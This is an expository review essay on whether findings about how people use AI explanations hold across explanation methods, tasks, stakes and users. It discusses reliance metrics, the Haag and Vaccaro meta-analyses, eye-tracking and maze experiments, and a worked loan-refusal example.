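# Do findings about how people use AI explanations hold across explanation methods, tasks and stakes?

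## What it means to use an explanation

Explainable AI is a research field that tries to make the output of AI systems understandable to the people who work with them or are affected by their decisions. Many accurate models compute their answers from millions of numerical parameters, and people can't tell why a model gave an answer just by looking at those numbers. Researchers have therefore developed explainers, methods that produce an explanation of a model's output, such as a ranked list of the factors that influenced it or a paragraph of reasons. The usual argument for explainers is that they help people make practical decisions. For example, a loan officer who can see why a system recommends a refusal should notice more often when the recommendation is wrong, and the applicant should have a better idea of what to do next.

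Many experiments have tested whether people use explanations in these ways. Typically, participants make a series of decisions with AI advice, some of them also see an explanation, and the researchers compare how well the two groups do. Each experiment involves a particular explanation method, task, group of people and level of stakes, so its result may reflect how people treat explanations in general or little more than that combination. Researchers can't tell which until it is clear what counts as using an explanation, and that is less obvious than it seems.

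### A refused loan

In an invented case, Maria asks a bank for a €12,000 loan. She earns €31,000 a year, started her current job fourteen months ago, owes €6,000 on credit cards and missed two repayments last year. The bank's model estimates her chance of default at 38%, and the bank normally refuses anyone above 25%. Jonas, a loan officer, sees the model's recommendation and can overrule it.

One kind of explainer would show Jonas a feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Suppose the average applicant has a 20% chance of default. Maria's missed repayments add 11 percentage points, her short time in the job 6 and her card debt 4, while her income subtracts 3, so her predicted chance is 38%. SHAP, one of the most widely cited explainers, divides the gap between the model's average output and its output for Maria among the features in this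 way. LIME, another, makes many slightly altered copies of her data, runs the model on them and fits a simple formula that imitates the model for applicants similar to Maria.

On images, a feature attribution appears as a heatmap. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) made heatmaps by sliding a blank 20-by-20-pixel square across a picture, ten pixels at a time, and recording how much the model's score for its chosen answer changed at each position. The colour was strongest where the score changed most.

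A counterfactual explanation shows a small change to the input that would have changed the output. Maria might read that she would have got the loan with no missed repayments and €2,000 less card debt. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives an example that later work often reuses, in which an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have been enough. The paper also warns that the smallest sufficient change may not be the most helpful one to know, and suggests offering several different ones. A review, *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), contrasts this kind of explanation with the bare reason "CreditScore was too low", which doesn't tell a refused applicant what to do. The review also notes that the advice holds only if the bank still uses the same model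 when the applicant comes back.

An example-based explanation would show Jonas similar past cases, perhaps three earlier applicants with short employment and recent missed payments, two of whom defaulted. He would then have to judge whether they resemble Maria in the respects that matter. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, sorts these kinds of explanation by the question each one answers: why the model gave this output (feature attribution), how to get a different output (counterfactual), and which other cases the model treats alike (example-based).

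The fourth kind is the written rationale, which gives reasons in ordinary language and now usually comes from a language model. It can be made in two ways. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) ran SHAP, took the three features that contributed most to a prediction, and had a language model turn them into prose. Cohen and colleagues instead asked a language model to solve a visual puzzle and add three or four lines on the logic behind its answer. Both methods give readers fluent paragraphs, but the first starts from computed scores, while the second relies on the model's own account of its answer, and no step compares that account with the computation that produced the answer.

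### Looking and acting

Jonas may glance at the four scores, find them plausible and confirm a refusal he would have confirmed anyway. This is passive viewing, which means reading or looking at an explanation without doing anything because of it. Or he may notice that the missed repayments weigh heavily, open the payment record, find that a fault in the bank's direct debit caused both, and approve the loan. This is actionable use, which covers checking an answer, overriding it, asking for more information, editing the model where the system allows it, and acting in the world, as Maria does if she pays down her cards and applies again.

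Passive viewing does happen in practice. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) put eye-tracking glasses on 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom drew up shift plans as part of their jobs. The participants accepted or declined six suggested changes to a shift plan, once with a short reason under each suggestion (such as "reduction of overstaffing") and once without. The median share of viewing time spent on the suggestions was 18.8% without reasons and 23.7% with them. Participants accepted almost the same number of suggestions in both conditions, an average of 4.44 without reasons and 4.50 with them.

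With only 16 participants, a moderate effect could easily go unnoticed. The researchers also counted acceptances without scoring whether each was correct, so participants could have accepted different suggestions without changing the average. The share of viewing time spent on the shift plan itself fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. Rollwagen and colleagues take this to mean that the reasons reduced the need to verify by eye, but it could equally mean that people verified less.

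*Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (Mansi, Kim and Riedl, 2026) gives the fullest list so far of what people would do with explanations if the choice were theirs. It draws on interviews with nine doctors and five teachers, which lasted 72 minutes on average. The doctors imagined choosing a drug dose for a hospital patient with the help of an AI system, and the teachers imagined placing pupils in computer science courses. Both groups looked at a mock-up of the screen and thought aloud about what they would want from it and what they would do next.

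Mansi and colleagues identified 12 categories of information in the transcripts. Only two correspond closely to what explainers usually display: how the case's data connect to the output, and how different data would have changed it. Participants most often mentioned cross-references to sources they already trusted, such as the medical database PubMed or the state's teaching standards. Other categories included who had built the system, what colleagues had done with the same advice, and where to get help when something went wrong.

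The catalogue also lists 60 actions in three groups. Thirteen are interactions with the AI, such as correcting a wrong entry or asking for a different view of the data. Another 17 are external actions, such as ringing the pharmacist or giving up on the system. The remaining 30 are what Mansi and colleagues call mental state actions, mainly changes in what the person believes, expects or feels. Across all the interviews, they counted 2,190 mental state actions, 200 interactions with the AI and 270 external actions, so mental state actions made up about 82% of the total. One doctor, asked what action would follow from seeing the model's variables, suggested trusting the application more but immediately conceded that this was "not an active verb".

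It matters a great deal whether that doctor's answer counts. In an earlier framework built from the research literature, Mansi and Riedl (2023), in *Why Don't You Do Something About It?*, acknowledged that changes of mind are not traditionally part of "actionability". They included them because such changes can affect what a person does later. Deciding to keep using a system, for example, is not an outward action, but it affects later ones such as clicks and phone calls. This is a fair point about causes, but counting changes of mind makes actionable use very easy to find, since almost everyone who reads an explanation comes to believe something.

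The group is also more mixed than its name suggests. It includes comparing the output with other knowledge, which is a way of checking, and changing one's decision, which for Jonas would be the override itself. The 82% therefore does not measure passive viewing. The counts also record what 14 people said they would do with a screen whose buttons did not work, rather than observed behaviour.

Singh, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI*, used a much narrower definition, in which an explanation is actionable if people can use it to identify actions that would change the decision. They had in mind someone like Maria, who wants a different outcome, not someone who must judge whether the AI is right. In their study, 165 online workers imagined either applying for a loan or supervising an employee who might resign. When asked which of two explanations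 was more actionable, the workers preferred a list of concrete steps to a counterfactual explanation, and a counterfactual explanation to the profile of a typical case. Singh and colleagues called this perceived actionability, since nobody in the study was actually applying for a loan or trying to keep an employee.

An experiment by Cohen and colleagues shows how much the choice of definition matters. In it, 27 students solved visual puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could revise their answer each time. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, barely changed with the AI's answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 with the explanation. The students acted on the explanations if a change of belief counts as an action, but if actionable use requires doing something,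 most of what the experiment found is passive viewing, accompanied by an unwelcome rise in confidence without a rise in accuracy. The second, behavioural definition is more useful for comparing experiments because it allows an experiment to find that people did not use the explanations.

### Scoring the decisions

Most experiments do not record checking or phone calls. They present cases with known answers and score the final decisions, and the score has two components that are worth keeping apart. Agreement with correct advice, *a*, is the share of cases in which the person gives the AI's answer, out of those where the AI is right. Error recovery, *r*, is the share in which the person still gives the right answer, out of those where the AI is wrong. If the AI is right in a proportion *p* of all cases, then

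accuracy = *p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·*r*

Suppose the AI is right in 70 of 100 cases (*p* = 0.7), and people accept its answer in 90% of those (*a* = 0.9) and correct it in 30% of the other 30 (*r* = 0.3). Their accuracy is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.63 + 0.09 = 0.72, compared with 0.70 for the AI alone. It is higher because people correct nine of the AI's errors and reject only seven of its right answers. In general, a person improves on the AI's accuracy exactly when (1 − *p*)·*r* is larger than *p*·(1 − *a*).

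Suppose an added explanation makes the advice more persuasive whether it is right or wrong, so that agreement rises to 96% and error recovery drops to 16%. Accuracy is still 0.672 + 0.048 = 0.72. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would report no effect, although people now catch about half as many of the AI's mistakes. That may be tolerable for a bank, but not where the mistakes are the dangerous cases.

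The formula is just as useful when accuracy changes. In another experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave students questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI that was right 60% of the time. Students who saw only the AI's answer scored 48.5%, and those who also saw a written rationale scored 72.5%. Agreement rose from 62.5% to 89.2%, and error recovery rose from 27.5% to 47.5%. By the formula, 16 of the 24 points gained came from accepting good advice more often and 8 from catching bad advice more often.

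Explanations can lead people to more correct decisions without making them better at judging the AI's advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of advice that an AI derives from several types of input, found that explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, which would take someone from 60% correct to roughly 63.5%. Participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper cautions against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

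Researchers call that ability appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes two ways to fall short of it: overreliance (following the AI when it is wrong) and under-reliance (rejecting it when it is right). The rate of overreliance is 1 − *r* only when there are two possible answers, because with more than two a person can reject the AI's wrong answer and choose another wrong one.

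Some studies report only how often people follow the AI, which is close to useless by itself. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows this by calculating the range of accuracies possible at a given rate of following. The range is widest when people follow the AI exactly as often as it is right. If an AI is right in 70% of two-option cases and people follow it 70% of the time, their accuracy could range from 40%, if they override only correct answers, to 100%, if they override only mistakes.

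Agreement is also a weak sign of use because the person may already have reached the same decision. If Jonas had meant to refuse Maria before he saw the screen, his agreement with the AI would not show whether it influenced him. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore infers reliance only from cases in which the person's first answer differs from the advice, and then checks who was right and whether the person switched. This method requires collecting an answer before the advice appears, which many experiments do not do.

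### Comparing one experiment with another

Experiments use different tasks and scales, so a gain of five points in one may mean more than a gain of ten in another. To make results comparable, the standardised effect size divides the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, which measures the spread of individual scores. If one group averages 72% and the other 70%, and the standard deviation is 14 points, the effect size is 2/14, or 0.14. Haag uses a version called Hedges' *g*, which corrects for the overestimation of effect sizes in small samples.

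Haag's meta-analysis of 33 studies found that people with AI advice and explanations outperformed people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, and people with AI advice alone by 0.09. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person given explanations beats about 70% of people with no help and about 54% of people with advice alone. Only the second comparison isolates what the explanation adds. Both comparisons use the share of correct decisions, so they combine agreement and error recovery.

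A pooled average is also less informative the more the studies differ, which is called heterogeneity. Haag assumes that the studies don't all estimate a single true effect, so he fits a random-effects model, which gives the mean of a range of true effects. The statistic I² estimates how much of the variation between results is due to more than sampling luck. It is calculated from Q, the sum of the results' squared distances from the pooled average, with precise studies given more weight. If luck were the only source of variation, Q would be close to the number of results minus one. For explanations against advice alone, there were 68 results and Q was 133.48, so I² is (133.48 − 67)/133.48, or 50%. For explanations against no help, it was 86%.

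An I² of 50% means that about half of the variation in the studies' results reflects real differences between them rather than chance. Those differences may still be small, because I² does not measure their size. Even so, the average effect of 0.09 does not reliably predict the effect in the next hospital or bank. Explanations were more useful under some conditions than others, and the average does not identify those conditions.

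The studies also differ in how near they come to real use. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguished three levels of evaluation:

- Application-grounded evaluation has real users doing the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses, though it may shorten or simplify the task to make it easier to recruit them.
- Human-grounded evaluation has lay people doing a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. They might choose the better of two explanations, or predict what the model will output, a proxy task that some researchers suspect of making people passive in the first place.
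- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. It scores explanations by a formal property, such as how few features they mention, and presupposes that someone has already shown the property to matter to human readers.

Doshi-Velez and Kim added the rule that a claim should match the type of evaluation behind it. An experiment with students and puzzles can support a claim about how people read explanations, but it can't by itself support a claim about loan officers.

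Doshi-Velez and Kim also described a complete answer as a table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns, and a measurement in each cell of how well that method served that task. Once enough cells were filled, researchers could look for hidden factors that make two tasks or two methods alike, and predict the empty cells. They admitted that this would be expensive, since each cell needs an experiment in a real application.

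### Four ways a finding can fail to carry over

Without such a table, anyone who applies a published finding to a new setting is guessing that it holds there, and the guess can go wrong in four ways.

Findings about how people use heatmaps may not hold for written rationales, or for heatmaps made by a different method. Cohen and colleagues give the same caveat about their own results.

Doshi-Velez and Kim suspected that it would matter how much time a task allows and whether its goal is to justify one decision or to understand the whole model. A nurse at a bedside has seconds, while a scientist with a large data set may have days.

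**Stakes.** The stakes of a decision may be a bonus, a harm described in a story, or a real consequence for someone. Cohen and colleagues paid 10 shekels for each correct answer. In Singh and colleagues' study, participants stood to lose a hypothetical loan.

**User.** Students, crowd workers and ward managers bring different knowledge to the same explanation. Maria and Jonas have different roles, so they want different things from an explanation even if they understand it equally well.

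Experiments seldom vary these four one at a time. An experimenter who replaces students with ward managers will usually also change the task from puzzles to shift plans and the stakes from a bonus to colleagues' working hours. Any of these changes could then explain a difference between the two experiments' results.

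## The view that explanations add little almost everywhere

One view is that AI advice helps people make better decisions, but adding an explanation makes almost no further difference for nearly every explanation method, task and group of people. The small effect would itself be the finding that holds across settings. A hospital wondering whether heatmaps would help its nurses wouldn't need to run an experiment with nurses, because it could expect very little benefit.

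A low average effect doesn't show that explanations add little almost everywhere. Large gains in some settings and losses in others could average out to almost nothing, and then it would matter a great deal which setting the hospital resembled. The view is right only if the effects are small in nearly every setting, so their spread matters as much as their mean.

### Explained advice and bare advice

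The firmest support comes from Haag's meta-analysis. Haag screened 786 records from three databases, followed citations from the relevant papers, and included 27 articles reporting 33 studies. Each study had a control group, showed explanations during the task, and scored people's decisions as right or wrong. Haag excluded studies in which the same people worked under several conditions, because practice in one condition carries over to the next. He also excluded studies in which participants had to guess what the model would predict, so the small effect he found can't be attributed to that kind of task.

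The gain of 0.52 over no help has a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of averages that fits the data) of 0.28 to 0.76, and the gain of 0.09 over AI advice without explanations has an interval of 0.01 to 0.16. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, the first gain is about 7 points and the second just over 1. The two figures come from partly different studies, with 4,589 participants in the first comparison and 7,706 in the second, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the exact contribution of the advice. But the difference between them is large enough to support Haag's conclusion that most of the improvement comes from the AI's answer.

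Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated every study with RoB 2, a standard checklist for randomised experiments. It covers, among other things, whether the researchers really assigned people to groups at random, dropped participants afterwards or reported only some of their results. Seventeen studies were at low risk of bias, twelve raised some concerns and four were at high risk. The table shows the effect of adding an explanation to AI advice at each level of risk, and then for each type of explanation.

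| Results included | Effect of adding an explanation | In percentage points, if the standard deviation is 14 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.09 | 1.3 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | 0.7 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | 1.5 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 | 3.9 |
| Feature attribution | 0.11 | 1.5 |
| Example-based | 0.07 | 1.0 |
| Counterfactual | −0.02 | −0.3 |

The effect of adding explanations is larger in studies with a higher risk of bias, and the differences between the three risk levels are larger than chance would readily produce. Without the high-risk studies, the average effect falls to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15, so it is no longer clearly above zero. Comparisons of AI support with no help at all don't show this pattern, since low-risk studies found a larger effect (0.62) than those with some concerns (0.37). Weaker methods therefore seem to inflate the estimated effect of explanations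 but not that of AI support overall. However, that conclusion rests on only four high-risk studies, and Haag rated a study as low risk even if it had no published analysis plan, as long as it had no other fault.

The differences between types of explanation are small enough to be chance, which supporters of this view can take as a sign that the method hardly matters. But a real difference could easily have gone undetected. The interval runs from −0.26 to 0.21 for counterfactual explanations and from −0.14 to 0.27 for example-based ones, so either type could be twice as useful as feature attribution, or mildly harmful.

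Haag also included anchor explanations in the counterfactual group. An anchor is nearly the opposite of a counterfactual, because it shows which changes to the input would leave the output the same. Maria might read that the model would refuse her whatever her income, given her two missed repayments and short time in her job. That could help Jonas understand the refusal, but it wouldn't tell Maria how to get the loan. So the −0.02 doesn't measure the effect of counterfactual explanations alone. The review covered only the three types in the table, which leaves out written rationales. That is a serious gap in a claim about explanations in general, because a rationale went with a gain of 24 points in the LSAT experiment by Cohen and colleagues.

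### What the average says about the next setting

The interval from 0.01 to 0.16 describes uncertainty about the mean. The range in which the result for the next hospital or bank will fall is a good deal wider, and the two are easy to confuse.

Haag's figures allow a rough estimate of how much the true effect varies between settings. The interval extends two standard errors, or about 0.075, on either side of the mean, so one standard error is about 0.0375. If all 68 results were equally precise, the variance of a single result would be 68 × 0.0375², or about 0.096. With an I² of 50%, half of that, 0.048, reflects real differences between settings. The true effects would then have a standard deviation of √0.048, or about 0.22, and 95% of them would lie within two standard deviations of the mean, between roughly −0.35 and 0.53. If scores have a standard deviation of 14 points, adding an explanation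 could lower them by 5 points in one setting and raise them by 7 in another. This spread counts against the view that explanations add little almost everywhere.

However, five of the 68 results lay unusually far from what the model predicted. When Haag removed them, the mean hardly changed (0.10, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.16), but I² fell from 50% to 15%, and chance alone could plausibly account for the remaining variation. The same rough calculation now gives a range from about −0.1 to 0.3. The other 63 results are therefore compatible with a small effect that is much the same across tasks, methods and participants. This is probably the best single piece of evidence for the view.

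Removing the results furthest from the mean is bound to make the rest agree better, so their agreement is weaker evidence for this view than it looks. With 68 results, chance alone would put about three beyond Haag's cut-off, so the five that fell beyond it probably include some chance results and some settings in which explanations really helped or hurt. Weak methods don't account for the spread either, since I² was still 53% after Haag excluded the high-risk studies.

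Haag doesn't endorse this view. He thinks the five results probably reflect differences in context and calls the effect of explanations "highly contingent", in line with cognitive fit theory, which holds that information helps when its form suits the task. Readers who accept every number in the meta-analysis can therefore still disagree about whether the five results are noise or the cases worth studying. Further averaging won't settle that disagreement. An experiment that recreated the conditions behind one of the five results and checked whether the unusual effect recurred would be more informative.

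The meta-analysis also covers only classification, in which people choose between fixed answers such as "will repay" and "will default". It excludes tasks such as estimating a price, ranking candidates and revising a shift plan. In some studies, the control group, which got the AI's advice without an explanation, also saw how confident the AI was. That may have given them some of the help an explanation provides, leaving less for the explanation to add.

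### A wider range of experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reviewed a wider range of experiments in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, gathering 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. About a tenth of the effect sizes came from tasks in which people created something, such as a text, and nearly all the rest came from decision tasks. To be included, an experiment had to report how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together.

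On average, people working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI.

Explanations made no clear difference to either figure. The gain over people alone was 0.62 in the 142 effect sizes where the AI gave an explanation and 0.65 in the 228 where it didn't. The shortfall against the better of people alone and the AI alone was 0.25 with an explanation and 0.21 without. Both differences slightly favor the cases without explanations, but they could easily be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may wish to "de-emphasize this line of inquiry" and instead study the factors that did account for the results.

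The most important of these factors was whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people did better, people and the AI together beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI did better, the two together did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. These results differ by a full standard deviation, while results with and without an explanation differed by 0.04. One set of experiments in the collection used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time in each. People classifying pictures of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was less than the 73% they would have scored by accepting all its answers.

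Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis is broader than Haag's but gives less direct evidence about explanations. Haag compared groups within the same study, so both groups had the same task and AI. Vaccaro and colleagues compared experiments that had explanations with experiments that didn't, and these may differ in many other ways. For instance, if researchers tend to add explanations to tasks that people find hard, the comparison could hide a real benefit. Both analyses also include the same 2021 paper by Bansal and colleagues on reviews and law school questions, so they aren't two independent confirmations.

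The results also varied widely, with an I² of 98% for the comparison with the stronger of the two. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that some factors work only in combination, for example that an explanation's effect depends on the type of AI, but they had too few studies to check. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that the null result may also have arisen because most of the experiments never told participants whether their answers were right.

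More recent evidence from the same team counts against this view. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, used AI agents to find and code experiments involving generative AI. It collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, hardly any of which were in the earlier collection. This time, people gained more over working alone when the AI provided an explanation. If explanations were unrelated to the gains, a difference at least this large would occur about twice in a thousand times (p = 0.002).

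That does not yet show that the explanations caused the gains. The researchers tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and they describe these analyses as exploratory. As in 2024, they compared different experiments, and those with explanations may have had other advantages. They report the link only for the gain over people alone, and give no indication that explanations helped people and AI together do better than the better of the two alone. Even so, a null result from experiments up to 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI, is now a poor reason to expect no benefit from a language model's explanations.

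### How closely people read

The view would be more convincing if there were a known mechanism for it. If people barely look at explanations, that would account for the small effects found so far and give a reason to expect small effects elsewhere.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found such evidence by accident in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* They had set out to study trust and assumed that participants would read the explanations in detail. In their online experiment, people looked at data on 15 university students, including grades, family background and debts, and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. They did not find out whether they had been right.

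One group saw only the suggestion. Three others also saw a feature attribution, shown as coloured highlighting in the data table, a bar chart or a paragraph of text. The analysis covers 283 people, with 63 to 74 in each group.

In the later part of the study, one explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the answer that contradicted both the data and the AI. Of the participants who saw this explanation, 87% did not follow the instruction. Across the study, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases.

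The results don't support Spillner and colleagues' initial suspicion that these participants weren't taking the task seriously. The researchers had already excluded people who failed an ordinary attention check, and accuracy rose from 65.5% on the first choice to 72.3% on the final one. People who made their final choice in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those who took more than twenty seconds. People could therefore do well without much reading, though this hardly means that reading does harm, since hard cases probably take longer. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases, or 73%, so someone who ignored every explanation and always took the AI's answer would have done about as well as the participants.

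The hidden instruction was in the easiest case of the set, where everyone who saw it had already picked the same answer as the AI, so this result doesn't show that people never read explanations. Participants took about half as long over the final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. Spillner and colleagues suspect that people read closely when the advice surprises them. If so, in any experiment where people mostly agree with the AI, they will often view explanations passively, and the average result will be a poor guide to cases of disagreement, where an explanation could make a difference.

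When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer in 42.9% of cases. They switched more often when it was right (48%) than when it was wrong (34%), but they still rejected about half of its corrections.

The form of the explanation seems to have mattered here, although all three forms conveyed the same kind of information. Compared with no explanation, the text multiplied the odds of switching by 6.5 and the bar chart by 4.9, while the highlighting had no clear effect. For example, multiplying the odds by 6.5 would raise the share of people who switch from a third to about three quarters. These estimates are for participants with no previous experience of AI, and they are very imprecise, since the interval for the text runs from 2 to almost 22. For participants with such experience, the text multiplied the odds by only about 1.8.

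The groups being compared also got their AI answers from different sources. In the first round, the groups with no explanation and with highlighting saw AI answers that the researchers had chosen in advance. In the second, the groups with text and charts saw answers from a real model of the same accuracy. Some of the extra switching may therefore come from the change of AI.

The participants without AI experience who read the text switched to the AI's answer in 76.7% of the cases where the AI was right and they were wrong, and in 73.3% of the cases where the AI was wrong and they were right. So the text persuaded them almost equally well of good and bad advice. This counts against the idea that explanations add little because people ignore them, since these participants were apparently swayed by explanations that many of them can only have skimmed. But it fits the small average effects, since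 such gains and losses can cancel out.

### What a null effect on accuracy leaves open

Opposing influences can also cancel within the same person. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. The researchers made the AI's advice wrong half of the time, and about half of the participants saw SHAP explanations with it. The outcome of most interest was harmful switching, or giving up a correct first answer for the AI's wrong one. Afterwards, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed, and how far they held it responsible for the decisions.

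In the statistical model, people who found the AI more transparent made slightly more harmful switches overall (+0.17). They tended to trust the AI more and hold it more responsible, both of which went with more harmful switches (+0.43 combined). But among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it more transparent made fewer harmful switches (−0.26).

Simply comparing the two groups would have shown almost no effect. Seeing the explanations had a correlation of 0.105 with harmful switches, too small to distinguish from zero with 200 people, and only 0.039 with helpful switches. The proposed cause of these figures is less certain than the figures themselves, because participants rated the AI after the task. Someone who had followed the AI throughout might have rated it as competent to justify having done so. But the experiment shows how explanations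 could influence people in two directions and still produce almost no overall difference between the groups.

Accuracy also doesn't capture any use of an explanation that leaves the decision unchanged. The feature attribution might prompt Jonas to open Maria's payment record, where he finds that both missed repayments were genuine, and he then refuses the loan as the model advised. He has used the explanation to check the advice, but an experiment would score his decision the same as if he had never looked at the explanation.

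## The view that use depends on the task

Haag suspected that the few results far from his average came from differences in context. Other researchers treat context as central. They expect people to use an explanation when it suits the task, and to skim it or follow it blindly when it doesn't. If they are right, Haag's small average describes hardly any individual task.

Nobody disputes that results differ from task to task. The view adds to that observation only if it includes a reason why an explanation should help with one task and not another, and if researchers can check that reason before they know the result. Otherwise, any gain or failure can be attributed afterwards to how well the explanation suited the task.

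### Why the task might matter

Cognitive fit theory is the older of two proposed reasons. Iris Vessey, an information systems researcher, proposed it in 1991, long before anyone applied it to AI. *Adaptive cognitive fit* (2022) describes it as a theory about spatial and symbolic tasks. According to the theory, when the presentation of information doesn't match the task, people need more effort to form a mental picture of the problem, and they make worse decisions.

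Suppose Jonas wants to know whether Maria's card debt has been rising. He can see the trend immediately in a line graph, but with a table of monthly balances he has to compare the numbers himself. If he wants to know exactly what she owed in March, the table is better. By the same reasoning, a heatmap should help people judge pictures, and a written rationale should help them judge arguments.

However, *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compared a chat assistant built on a language model with a graphical dashboard for industrial tasks, and concluded that the type of display did not by itself determine how well a tool suited a task. In principle, the dashboard's visual display should have suited one of the simpler tasks. The paper suggests that at such low complexity any advantage of the display was too small to outweigh the effort of operating the dashboard.

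The other proposed reason is a cost-benefit account centred on effort, which Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) borrowed from behavioural economics in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. A person who sees an AI's answer can rely on it or engage with the task by solving it alone or verifying the answer, using an explanation if there is one. In this account, people weigh the effort of each option against what a right answer is worth to them, mostly without being aware of it. Overreliance is therefore a choice that can change with the circumstances, not an unavoidable bias.

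The account could also explain why so many experiments found no benefit. Their explanations may not have made the AI's answers easier to verify. In a reading test, studying the AI's written rationale takes about as much effort as reading the passage. Someone who guesses the calories in a photographed meal gains little from a list of ingredients with a calorie estimate for each, because every estimate needs checking too.

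A simple inequality can illustrate the account, though Vasconcelos and colleagues don't write it this way. Let *k* be the cost of checking the explanation, *s* the cost of solving the task alone, and *V* the value of a right answer. The AI is right with probability *p*, and *d* is the chance that a check exposes a wrong answer and leads to the right one. If solving the task alone is about as reliable as checking, a person checks the explanation when

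*k* < *s* and *k* < (1 − *p*)·*d*·*V*

The first condition means that checking the AI's answer takes less effort than solving the task. The second makes checking worthwhile, because a check changes the outcome only when the AI is wrong.

If an AI is right 80% of the time, a check exposes 90% of its errors, and a right answer earns a 50-cent bonus, then checking is worth 0.2 × 0.9 × 50 = 9 cents. Someone who values their time at $12 an hour should spend at most 27 seconds on it. With a one-cent bonus, the limit is about half a second. The table applies this rule to mazes, using invented times for checking and solving.

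| Situation | Time to check | Time to solve alone | Longest check worth making | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard maze, path drawn on it, 50 cents | 15 s | 90 s | 27 s | Check the explanation |
| Hard maze, path drawn on it, 1 cent | 15 s | 90 s | 0.5 s | Accept the AI's answer |
| Hard maze, path in words, 50 cents | 60 s | 90 s | 27 s | Accept the AI's answer |
| Easy maze, path drawn on it, 50 cents | 6 s | 5 s | 27 s | Solve it alone |

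The rule also implies that as AI improves, people become less likely to catch its remaining errors. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the 50-cent bonus would justify less than 7 seconds of checking, and the person in the first row would stop.

### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with online workers. Participants looked for a maze's true exit among four candidates, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

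In the first study, 340 people worked on easy (10 by 10 cells), medium (25 by 25) or hard (50 by 50) mazes. Without explanations, people followed wrong AI suggestions more often in medium mazes than in easy ones. Highlighted paths clearly reduced this overreliance only in the hard mazes, although the researchers had predicted a reduction in the medium ones too.

The estimated reductions, in the units of the statistical model, were 0.16 for easy mazes (interval −1.68 to 2.17), 0.92 for medium mazes (−0.31 to 2.08) and 1.74 for hard mazes (0.89 to 2.76). They rise in the predicted order, but the intervals overlap a great deal. The main analysis tested the effect at each difficulty level separately and did not test whether the effects differed between levels. It gives good evidence that explanations helped in hard mazes, but much weaker evidence that they helped more in hard mazes than in medium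 ones.

The second study gave some participants the path as a list of directions ("left, up, right" and so on) beside the maze, instead of highlighting it. They followed wrong suggestions more often than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as often as people who saw no explanation. Because both forms described the same path, the extra work of following the directions probably explains the difference. But cognitive fit theory, which treats verbal directions as a poor match for a spatial task, predicts the same result, so this study can't distinguish between the two accounts.

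An exploratory third study made the AI's mistakes as obvious as possible by turning the path blue once it had crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion. The group was tiny, but the result counts against the idea that people follow an AI whatever they see.

The fourth study varied the reward. Each of its 114 participants solved hard mazes under two bonuses in turn, half the mazes for one cent per correct answer and half for 50 cents. Overreliance was lower at 50 cents. As in the first study, it was also lower among people who saw highlighted paths.

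These results fit the account, but they don't show that bonuses led people to check the explanations. The comparison of bonuses pooled people who had explanations with people who didn't, so it shows only that money made people more careful about wrong suggestions. They might have spent the extra effort on solving the mazes themselves.

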